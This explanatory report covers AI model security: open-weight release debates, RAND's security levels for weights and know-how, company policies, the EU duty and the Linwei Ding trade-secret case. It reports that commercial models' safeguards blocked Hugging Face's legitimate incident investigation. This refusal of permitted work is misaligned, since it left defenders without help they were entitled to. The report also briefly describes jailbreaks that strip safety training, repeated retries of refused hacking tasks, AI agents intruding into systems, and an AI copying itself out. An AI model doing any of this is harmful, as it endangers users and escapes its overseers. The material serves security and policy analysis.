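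So holding weights back seems to gain between four months and most of a year. AISI treats this as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses. A few months can be enough to fix software, but it is hardly enough to prepare defences against biological threats.

The delay could change, because it depends on developers continuing to spend money on strong models and then choosing to give them away. AISI also warns that its figures cannot be used to predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability it saw in two closed models in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

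### The argument against release

The first argument against publishing a dangerous model's weights is that nobody can undo it. The developer can no longer withdraw the model or make anyone switch to a corrected version.

The argument also relies on the claim that safeguards inside the model won't hold, and there is good evidence for this. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues broke a model's safety training with ten hostile examples for less than 20 cents. Often an attacker doesn't even need to do that. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and risky biology tasks it was given by the safety group SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers simply tried again a few times.

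Supporters of openness reply that the safeguards on closed models fail too. The 20-cent attack used a service that OpenAI sold for customising a closed model. Another group, Far.ai, found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of recent closed models from xAI and Google. These findings narrow the difference between open and closed models but do not remove it, because the developer of a hosted model can fix a weakness once somebody reports it.

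A more promising reply is that developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times as effective against hostile retraining as adding defences afterwards, though it may also remove useful knowledge. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained it for harmful purposes to test its safety, and reported that it stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. That result is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself, on a model much less capable than its best.

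Even a model with no safeguards is a concern only if it adds to existing dangers. Policy researchers call this added danger marginal risk. In July 2026, American and British government testers gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 41 tasks that involved attacking real software flaws. It never ran arbitrary code, the most serious outcome. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, averaged 20 successes, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, another DeepLearning.AI article.

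The results for GLM-5.3 are more worrying. Epoch AI reported in October that the model could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. Firefox's developers publish corrected code before users receive the update, so an attacker can study the correction to find the flaw. The model produced attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. This also shortens the time defenders have to prepare, because a fix doesn't protect users until they install it.

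Marginal risk is a sensible test for a single release, but it works poorly for a series of releases. Each developer can truthfully say that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one released, and Bengio and colleagues warn that these small steps can add up to a large increase in risk.

The argument only applies to models with dangerous abilities. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Senate in July 2023 that the open models of the time posed relatively limited risks, and he has since called harmless open-weight models a public good. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's AI chief, doesn't believe this is Amodei's real position. In NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit*, he accuses Amodei of exaggerating the dangers since 2019 so that governments would ban open models and leave Amodei in control. The Firefox result doesn't depend on Amodei's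 motives.

### The argument for release

Defenders of open weights say that many outsiders will examine a model more thoroughly than its developer can. AISI, for example, uses open-weight models for some of its own safety research. But finding a flaw in an open-weight model doesn't repair the copies already in use.

The evidence on competition is clearer. Any company with suitable computers can sell access to an open-weight model, which pushes the price down towards the cost of computing. AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The European bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from American tools to Chinese open-weight models and says its coding costs fell by 90%, according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*.

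Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest reason for openness is to prevent a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Published weights let many companies run and adapt a strong model but don't enable them to train the next one, so a small group still decides what gets built and whether to publish it.

Poorer countries have another reason to want open weights. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a finding that only 39 countries host large public cloud-computing centres and only 30 of those offer AI chips. Most governments can't train a frontier model, but they can download a smaller one, adapt it to a local language and keep their citizens' data at home. Gomes admits that running somebody else's model is not the same as being able to build one. It still gives a government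 much more independence than renting access from a foreign company that can cut it off.

### Whether restriction moves use elsewhere

Gomes also argues that restriction can backfire, because people who cannot get a model through a supervised channel will find an unsupervised one, and the authorities will see less than before. If he is right, the main argument for control is also a reason not to restrict access.

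He points to an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's AI chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The case shows that some buyers evade controls, but not how many others gave up, which we would need to know to judge whether the controls reduced risk overall.

Gomes also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research company Gartner, in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their employers had banned. But such tools include hosted services like ChatGPT, which their developers can monitor, so employees who evaded their employer's supervision may still have been using some of the most closely monitored models. His remaining figure, that Hugging Face had over two million public models by 2025, shows how popular open models are when they are freely available, but is little evidence of what happens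 when they are restricted.

A fair test would compare what people used before and after a restriction. In June 2026 a US order led Anthropic to turn off two of its strongest models for every customer, and Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the next morning. Nolan notes the timing in *Zhipu Shipped a 1M Open-Weight Frontier on Huawei Silicon* but concedes that the events were not strictly connected. Z.ai must have prepared its launch well beforehand, and the timing cannot show that anyone switched from Anthropic's models to GLM-5.2.

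Price is also a rival explanation, as Revolut's move shows. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* agrees that Chinese models win largely on price, but adds that American companies publish open-weight models too irregularly for developers to plan around them. This supports Gomes better than most of his own evidence does, because it describes people choosing a Chinese model partly for lack of an American one.

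It is unclear whether China is a less governed place. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping both praised openness and called for AI to be secure and controllable in a July speech. Webster thinks the government hasn't yet decided how to balance the two. Its current rules deal more with political content and social stability than with catastrophic misuse. In any case, once someone runs the weights on a private server, neither government can easily see how they are used.

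Gomes's claim is most plausible when one country restricts models that have close substitutes abroad. It may be wrong about models with a real lead, which worry people most. These have no substitute for several months, so keeping their weights private would mostly prevent use during that time rather than shift it to other models.

### Hugging Face's investigation

A security emergency provided better evidence for openness. In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Its staff had to reconstruct what the intruders had done from more than 17,000 recorded events, and they wanted an AI model to read them. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading models from commercial providers, but the providers' safeguards blocked the work because the records were full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator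 from an attacker.

The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen passwords and other sensitive data in the records stayed on site. A defender with access only to hosted models would have lost time.

GLM-5.2 was useful here because it did what it was asked, which is also why SaferAI found it alarming. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can help fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a criminal gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face has skilled engineers and its own computers, which most hospitals lack.

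The company advises defenders to test a self-hosted model before they need one, but it doesn't conclude that hosted models should drop their safeguards. Commercial providers could also approve known security teams in advance and relax the safeguards for them. That might have prevented the refusals, but the investigators would still have had to send stolen passwords to another company during a break-in.

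Z.ai tried a similar arrangement with its next model, GLM-5.3. At the launch in August, it delayed publishing the weights because of the hacking risk and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) and DeepLearning.AI. Unlike Meta in 2023, it did not start by handing out the weights. But by late September, when Anthropic published a report on the model's dangers, anyone could download them.

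## Security levels for model weights, and how the developers rate

A developer that keeps its weights private still has to protect them from theft. Developers, critics and journalists now rate this protection on the scale of security levels that RAND proposed in its 2024 study, *Securing AI Model Weights*.

### RAND's attackers and levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways someone might gain access to a model's weights, sorted into nine categories. Several categories, such as pressure on employees and physical entry to a building, need little or no hacking, so a company with excellent software security can still have its weights stolen.

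RAND then divided attackers into five classes by their resources. Experts estimated how likely each class was to succeed with each method in a single operation against an ordinary technology company. In one example from RAND's announcement of the study, an amateur had less than a 20% chance and the most capable state more than 80%. Eight of the 38 methods were infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for states, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against those eight. The estimates are rough averages of opinion, and the experts disagreed far more about states than about criminals.

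RAND defines each of its security levels by the class of attacker that a developer at that level could probably stop. The higher levels also require several independent layers of defence, so that one failure doesn't expose the weights.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent layers required |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and indiscriminate attacks | None specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | None specified |
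| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Two |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state agencies, which can mount over 100 a year | Four |
| SL5 | Most of the handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Eight |

SL3 is the first level that covers insiders. A developer at SL3 keeps every copy of the weights in a few central systems, on dedicated machines. Staff run the model through software designed to prevent copying, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. The developer watches for unusual activity, sets decoys to expose intruders, and hires an elite outside team that is given full knowledge of the design to test its systems. RAND's experts disagreed over how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the number had to fall to the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary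 or unworkable.

At SL5, the weights are kept on a network with no connection to the outside world, except for copies that serve customers. Nobody may go near them unsupervised. Software and hardware must come from the developer or an extremely reliable supplier, and the weights must be protected as strictly as the US government requires for its most secret intelligence. Engineers may not plug in an outside device to diagnose a failure in an important system, even if this prolongs the outage. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

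RAND found that, at the time, companies had not widely adopted its most urgent recommendations, although they could have put all of them in place within a year. These included storing model weights centrally, authorising fewer people to access them and having outsiders test security.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

From SL4 upwards, RAND wants hardware that limits how much data can leave the machines holding the weights. Suppose a developer sets the limit at 1 gigabyte a day. A 1-terabyte model would then take

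1,000 gigabytes ÷ 1 gigabyte per day = 1,000 days

to get out, or about two years and nine months, compared with a little over two hours on an ordinary office connection. The limit works even if nobody notices the theft, as long as an intruder can't change it from inside. By the time the last piece arrived, the model would be badly out of date.

The developer has to choose the limit carefully. Engineers can often store a model's weights less precisely, at half a byte each, with some loss of quality, which would cut the time to 500 days. If the company keeps copies at ten sites, each with its own limit of 1 gigabyte, an intruder who controlled all ten could finish in 100 days. The limit should therefore apply to all the sites together.

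The limit also interferes with ordinary work. At about four characters per token, a gigabyte a day is 250 million tokens of plain text. In a company with 5,000 employees, that gives each person 50,000 tokens, or some 37,000 words. This is plenty for asking questions, but AI agents that write code and run experiments all day could use it up quickly. A public service couldn't operate under such a limit. If 100 million people each received 1,000 words a day, the replies would come to roughly 600 gigabytes, and a limit loose enough for that traffic would let a terabyte out in less than two days. The defence is much better suited to a model that a company uses internally than to one that it sells.

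RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some said the limits prevented theft very effectively with little effect on legitimate work, while others said they were useless and would severely harm that work. The experts may have disagreed partly because they were imagining different uses of the model.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, suggest ways to work within a tight limit on how much data can leave. Staff can do the work that needs the most data next to the weights and send out only the results. A model's written reasoning can stay inside while its final answer leaves. The strongest model might send out just a plan for an experiment, which a weaker model outside would carry out. All of this assumes that the weights are much larger than the output people need. If they aren't, Thiergart and colleagues say, a developer must find another defence.

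A limit on network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, so developers also need guards and searches. It does little to protect know-how, since a few pages of notes can contain a valuable idea. It also doesn't prevent distillation, in which a rival trains a model on answers that the company has willingly sent out. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that distillation bypasses the defences American companies have built for their weights.

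### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It wants them to be ready to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but doesn't expect them to work under those conditions all the time. The Task Force published its first draft standard in March 2026 and updated it in June. By its count, the standard adds 43 controls, in ten families, to a catalogue of security measures that the US government already uses. Its technical group has about 100 members, including security engineers from the leading AI companies.

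The attacker in the draft has the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years and up to $1 billion to spend. Thiergart and colleagues picture the target as a company whose AI systems are close to doing AI research by themselves. Such a company might earn more by using its best model internally than by selling access to it, and a foreign state would have a strong reason to steal the model.

The draft calls for a network with no outside connections. The network contains what Thiergart and colleagues call weight enclaves, each in a single building, where only tested and approved programs can run. Experiments written by AI systems run elsewhere on the network, on confined machines that cannot access the weights directly. The buildings follow the rules for rooms where US intelligence agencies handle secrets. They have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, normally no windows, and shielding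 to keep radio signals in. Wireless devices are forbidden, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times.

A company can't add much of this at short notice. It would have to choose sites and build the shielding into its buildings from the start. Chip designers take years to develop new security features, so a customer has to ask for them before the design is settled. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on a separate processor for some of their protection, and that the makers of commercial chips don't claim to resist physical attacks. Vetting staff takes time too. The draft sorts them into five levels of sensitivity, and those at the top need interviews, checks with people who know them and continuing supervision.

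Thiergart and colleagues say that a private company may be unable to vet its employees well enough without government help, and that no reliable method exists for finding malicious material that a capable attacker has hidden in training data. They also don't know whether anyone can secure long-distance connections against a state. If not, staff would have to carry large files between sites on encrypted disks, which could make it impractical to train one model across several data centres. Their draft does not yet include measures designed specifically for an AI system that tries to copy itself to outside computers, although many defences against spies would help.

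The draft also makes outside oversight harder. A developer's own security chief or site manager certifies that its buildings comply, and anyone without the highest clearance needs an escort at all times. That presumably includes government inspectors, who would be escorted by the people they are inspecting. A law could solve this by giving inspectors their own clearances and a right of entry, though a few more people would then know how the defences work.

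### The reported ratings

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic rate at or slightly below level three on RAND's scale, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters couldn't verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", as quoted in Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*.

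Neither company confirmed or disputed a security level in its reply. The Greek news site Protothema reported that OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it used many layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic said it had invested heavily in protecting its weights but that more was needed against advanced states. It called this a national security problem that companies and governments had to work on together.

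The rating is plausible, since *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article on AI security, also puts frontier developers at roughly SL3. But the rating is less precise than it sounds. RAND did not design its levels as a pass-or-fail test for companies, and it calls judging real systems against them difficult and even controversial. The coverage doesn't explain who carried out the assessments or which measures were missing. The missing measures matter because SL3 covers both outside criminals and the company's own employees. A developer "slightly below" SL3 could be good at keeping criminals out and still be unable to stop a determined engineer on its own staff.

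That week, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to some of the encryption that protects banks, governments and private messages, though not an immediate and widespread one. A foreign state that stole a model able to make such discoveries might use it to read messages it had already intercepted.

Some American politicians and former officials want more than voluntary effort. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, raised the issue of AI model security in letters dated 30 September 2026. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do a lot more and should "frankly be required" to. Rosen thinks the companies also need help that only the government can give, such as secret assessments of foreign threats. She admits that the stronger measures, such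 as isolated networks and tighter limits on employees' access, could slow the companies' work.

### What the companies promise

Anthropic uses its own scale, which has a confusingly similar name. In May 2025 it activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes measures against both misuse of the model and theft of its weights. The measures against theft cover criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and states that use broad, untargeted methods, but not states that develop new methods for a specific target.

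On 14 May 2025, shortly before activating ASL-3, Anthropic also narrowed the standard's coverage of insiders. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, a term that covers people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Readers of the policy disagree about how many employees this leaves out, but the excluded employees seem to be the ones best placed to steal a model. RAND's SL3 includes disgruntled employees and makes no such exception. Anthropic can therefore meet ASL-3 and still fall short of RAND's SL3, which would be consistent with the rating in the Financial Times.

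Anthropic made a broader change in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February 2026. The company had promised to pause development if it couldn't provide adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise for cases where it has no significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on a published safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with outside review. Version 3.4, effective in July, kept this structure and an appendix on commitments that depend on competitors.

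Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is unusually open about the gaps. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document, says that Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and states with previously unknown techniques from the scope of its protections. The company added that no frontier developer could yet withstand them. It listed ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people for access to the weights, and a rule that only approved programs may run. In the public version, it removed its caveats on six of the ten without saying which six. The security reason is obvious, but the public cannot tell whether a missing caveat is small or makes the control nearly worthless.

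Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder. It is renting computing power from more suppliers, some with less mature security than others, and its models are improving faster than its defences. It also thinks that its stricter customer checks and its efforts to make distillation harder could make theft more attractive, because they leave a foreign laboratory with fewer other ways to get the model's abilities.

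OpenAI's and Google's commitments are similarly conditional. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 says the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 uses RAND's scale, recommending roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or hacking, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Thiergart and colleagues asked for SL5 for the latter. The framework warns that such measures work well only if other developers adopt them too.

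These clauses respond to a real problem. If one company slows down to protect its weights and a less careful rival overtakes it, the most capable model may end up with the company whose security is worst. But if all companies reserve the right to relax their security when others do, their promises offer little protection under competitive pressure, when people most need them. A legal minimum would remove the excuse for relaxing it from the companies it covers.

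### The European duty

The European Union has such a minimum, although a vague one. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The law presumes that a model carries this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The duty has applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine companies that break it up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

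The Act does not say what "adequate" means. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show they comply. A company that signs it must state which attackers its defences are meant to stop, including outsiders not working for a state, insiders, and any others it should expect given what its model can do. The first two groups are close to those SL3 covers. Whether the list must include foreign intelligence agencies depends on the model, and the company judges this first.

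The Code also suggests measures such as keeping track of every copy of the weights, encrypting them in storage and vetting the people who can access them. The duty lasts until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little from such a model. Under this exemption, each strong open-weight release can reduce the number of models that companies have to protect.

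The signatories must tell the EU's AI Office about serious security breaches, including theft of weights, within five days of learning about them. Thefts that a company never detects will therefore go unreported. The reports go to the regulator rather than the public, so a company can keep its defences confidential without concealing a theft from the authorities.

### What the record proves

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025, and this seems to have remained true for another year. The Greek business site newmoney stresses that the ratings in the Financial Times describe how well the companies could resist an attack, not actual thefts of models.

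RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time was permanently leaked. One was Meta's LLaMA. The other was a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed in January 2024 that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Neither leak involved an intruder breaking into the developer's own systems.

One known break-in took information about AI technology rather than weights. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained details that employees had discussed there. OpenAI told its staff but decided against a public announcement, and the public learned of the break-in when The New York Times reported it in July 2024. If a leading developer could keep this quiet for over a year, the lack of announced thefts is not very reassuring.

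RAND gives other reasons for caution. Advanced state operations usually go on for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that most of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public. A state that uses a stolen model for its own research also has no reason to reveal the theft.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on who the thief is. Suppose that states had stolen weights on three occasions and that each theft had a one in five chance of becoming public. The chance that all three would stay hidden is

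0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51, or about 51%.

Hearing nothing would therefore be only weak evidence against three such thefts. Thefts by criminals seeking a ransom or activists seeking attention would be much easier to notice. If nine in ten of those became public, the chance of all three staying hidden would be one in a thousand. These probabilities are invented, but the contrast is probably right. The clean record is fairly good evidence that gangs and activists haven't been stealing frontier models, but little evidence that intelligence agencies haven't.

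### Whether any defence can stop a state

Some of RAND's experts believed that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. Many past breaches support this view. Foreign or unknown attackers have got into US intelligence agencies, Google, Microsoft and Iran's nuclear programme, all of which had strong reasons to protect themselves. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* adds recent Chinese operations against Microsoft and the US State Department, and cites the security company CrowdStrike, which measured a 150% rise in China-related activity in 2024.

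RAND warns that outsiders can be misled when they estimate a system's security by the cost of developing tools to break into it, because an intelligence agency often has the tools already and can reuse them at little extra cost. A company is in an even worse position if its own government wants the weights, since that government can use its legal powers and enter the building.

One reply is that even the best agencies have limits. RAND says these agencies mount their most demanding operations infrequently. Most of what they do is the routine work that SL4 should stop, so a state would have to use one of its scarce top teams to steal the weights of a company that reached SL4. An agency that uses a secret technique also risks exposing it and losing the chance to use it on other targets. Money may matter less to a large state than having to choose between an AI company and, say, an enemy's military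 communications.

A defence that only delays theft can also be valuable, because open-weight models have recently caught up with closed ones in less than a year. If a state needs 18 months to steal a model, the stolen model may be no better than one it could download by then. This argument is weaker for models that could help make biological weapons, because those models stay dangerous even when they are old.

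The delay has to be longer than the time the developer loses by working under such restrictions. If an isolated network slowed a company's research by a year, a rival state could catch up without stealing anything. RAND's experts argued most about the measures in SL4 and SL5 that would reduce productivity and collaboration the most, and estimates of those losses varied widely. The Task Force's plan to prepare SL5 in advance and switch it on later would postpone some of the slowdown, but it only works if the company recognises in time that it has built a model that needs SL5. Someone could also steal the weights during the months it takes to switch.

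## The Google trade-secret case: theft of know-how

Someone can steal a developer's knowledge of how to train and run its models even if the developer keeps its weights on a closely guarded network. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, with stealing trade secrets. The files he copied described the computers that Google uses for AI and did not include any model weights.

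### What Ding copied

Ding moved from China to California in 2010 for a master's degree, joined Google in 2019 and became a permanent US resident in 2021. His work on developing the company's supercomputing data centres gave him access to internal documents about TPUs, the AI chips Google designs, and the Nvidia chips it also uses. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files he took also covered networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer.

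The former Google engineer began uploading documents to a personal account on 21 May 2022 and continued until the following spring. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* puts the total at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors claimed that they contained 105 trade secrets in seven categories.

Google didn't know that Ding was also building a career in China. The Wire China, a business news site, reconstructed that career from the trial evidence. In the month of the first upload, he had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up. In June, Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer. In 2023 he left Rongshu and founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build AI supercomputers. MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment firm that trains new founders, took a 7% stake in Zhisuan.

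That November he told an audience in Beijing that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build systems on this scale. In his slides, he proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform and listed state-owned companies among his possible customers. He also applied to a Shanghai government programme for attracting overseas talent.

### How Google found out

Google first questioned Ding on 8 December 2023, more than 18 months after the first upload. Its security staff had noticed 66 files going to his personal account and suspected he was about to leave and recruit colleagues. An investigator asked him on a video call whether he had another job or wanted one, and he said no. He signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case.

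Ding had taken the call in China. Before leaving, he had given his badge to an intern and asked her to swipe it at the office. Nobody at Google compared the badge records with his laptop's location. Later that month he downloaded the documents to his own computer.

An outsider then told Google about the Beijing presentation. The company suspended his access within about an hour and soon called the FBI, whose agents searched his home on 6 January 2024. He had a one-way ticket to Beijing for the next day.

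Google has one system that records about 3 trillion data points a day about its staff and another that logs six million uploads and downloads. But a member of its security team testified that the way Ding copied text removed the labels the software looked for. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence intelligence official, called the company's work on insider threats "horrific".

The tip also came partly through luck. Ding had to advertise his skills because he needed investors. An engineer who took the same documents to an established company or a government laboratory would have had no reason to give a public talk.

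### The defence

Ding's lawyers agreed that he had taken notes and started a business in China, but denied that the two were connected. They said the notes were for his own use. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the documents to anyone, or even opened them after uploading them. A defence expert thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system, or parts of it, from the 105 documents.

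The lawyers also disputed that the documents were trade secrets. To qualify, information must be valuable because it is secret, and the company must take reasonable steps to protect it, beyond marking it "confidential". The defence argued that much of the material was open to a wide range of Google's employees and contractors, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026).

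This is a fair criticism of Google's security, but it would be strange for a document to lose legal protection whenever many employees needed it. Engineers have to read the designs to build a data centre. Google did keep the files on an internal network, monitor uploads and refuse Ding access to some documents, and the jury sided with the prosecution.

The expert's argument bears more on the harm than on Ding's guilt. Having thousands of pages about a supercomputer evidently doesn't make it easy to convince an investor that you can build one. While Ding was still at Rongshu, a Chinese venture capital firm turned down his project because the pitch left too many technical points unexplained.

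### The verdict and the partial acquittal

In February 2025, prosecutors expanded the case to seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, with one count of each for every category of secrets. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison per count, compared with 10 for theft. It also requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. On 29 January 2026, the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts after about three hours.

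Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the seven espionage convictions on 20 August. The thefts the jury considered took place between May 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence about the Chinese government dated from September to December 2023. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his conclusion that by then Ding had merely developed an intent to "make money off the Chinese government". Prosecutors pointed to the download of December 2023, which fell within the later period, but Chhabria replied that they had never argued to the jury that the download was itself a theft.

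The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement, and the sentencing guidelines suggested six months at most. The judge considered that too little for a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", as quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. In a ruling less than two weeks earlier, he had called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

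For comparison, another former Google engineer, Anthony Levandowski, was sentenced to 18 months in prison for stealing a trade secret from the company's self-driving car project, according to the US Department of Justice.

Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Sanctions require less proof than a criminal conviction, so the acquittal didn't prevent them.

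A year in prison may not deter someone who expects to build a valuable company with stolen designs. A longer sentence would deter more people, but imprisoning someone does not remove the knowledge they gained from reading the designs.

### Why know-how is harder to contain than weights

In August 2022, Rongshu's chairman asked Ding to tell its software team about Google's internal library, and asked whether any confidentiality rules applied. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that a person's knowledge was not once they had left the job. He was partly right. Engineers may take their general skills to a new employer, but a trade secret can remain protected even if they have memorised it. Outsiders cannot easily tell which of the two an engineer is using. In September 2025, for example, Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to obtain trade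 secrets. OpenAI denied the allegation, which was not a court finding like the verdict on Ding.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work on model weights to the theft of know-how. It defines algorithmic insights as the new techniques, methods and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Ding's files fit this definition only partly, since many were about hardware, but they were hard to protect for the same reasons as algorithmic insights.

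The study cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. Over a year, the saving is a factor of

2^(12 ÷ 8) ≈ 2.8.

A laboratory that was a year behind and suddenly learned everything it had missed could therefore get the same result with roughly a third of the computing. The gain from stealing from one company would be smaller, because the estimate covers the whole field, including published ideas.

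A stolen insight can be more useful than a stolen model to a thief with enough chips, because it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards.

Insights are also small. A limit of 1 gigabyte a day on outgoing data would hold up a terabyte of weights for nearly three years. At about 3,000 characters a page, the text of 14,000 pages comes to

14,000 × 3,000 bytes = 42 megabytes,

which would pass the same limit in an hour. Ding's files included thousands of screenshots, which take up more space, but even at a megabyte a page they would have been out in two weeks.

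Some of the most valuable ideas can be stated briefly. Participants in RAND's workshop said the central idea of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. A training method may exist in code, in a slideshow for managers and in the memories of the people who developed it, so securing the code does not protect the other versions.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights. Six were not in the study of weights, including questioning staff in casual conversation, learning from former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts worried most about human sources, and thought even amateurs could exploit former employees or exposed passwords.

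### Five levels for insights

RAND's insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, use the same five classes of attacker as its security levels for model weights. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | What it demands of a research organisation |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Ordinary good practice, such as two-step logins, encrypted disks and software that detects intruders. Any employee can still read almost anything. |
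| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. Staff get security training, leavers go through a formal exit procedure, and whistleblowers have a protected way to report concerns. |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codewords and separate confidentiality agreements. The company screens new staff, watches for unusual behaviour, bans personal devices for AI research and controls copying and screen capture. |
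| ISL4 | Each compartment has its own encryption keys, and opening the most sensitive material takes two people. Staff need approval for foreign travel, report relationships that could expose them to pressure, and go through checks when leaving secure areas. |
| ISL5 | Staff in the top compartments work in only one, inside buildings that meet intelligence-agency standards. They need government clearance or its equivalent, can't work remotely and may have to live on site. |

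Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the lower levels with an invented company that has a secret recipe for training models cheaply. Dr Chen, who works on data in another team, wants to know how the recipe performs with different kinds of data. At ISL1, she opens the other team's files and reads the whole recipe. At ISL2, she asks her manager, and the other team's leader sends a summary. At ISL3, someone cleared for the recipe writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and sends it through a monitored channel. The transfer raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged anything before. A thief who breaks into Dr Chen's account gets the whole recipe at ISL1, but only a summary at ISL2 or ISL3.

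ISL3 is the level meant to stop people like Ding. Its controls on copying address the gap in Google's monitoring. Compartments would have kept him away from projects he didn't work on, but they might not have protected much else, since his job covered both Google's chips and Nvidia's.

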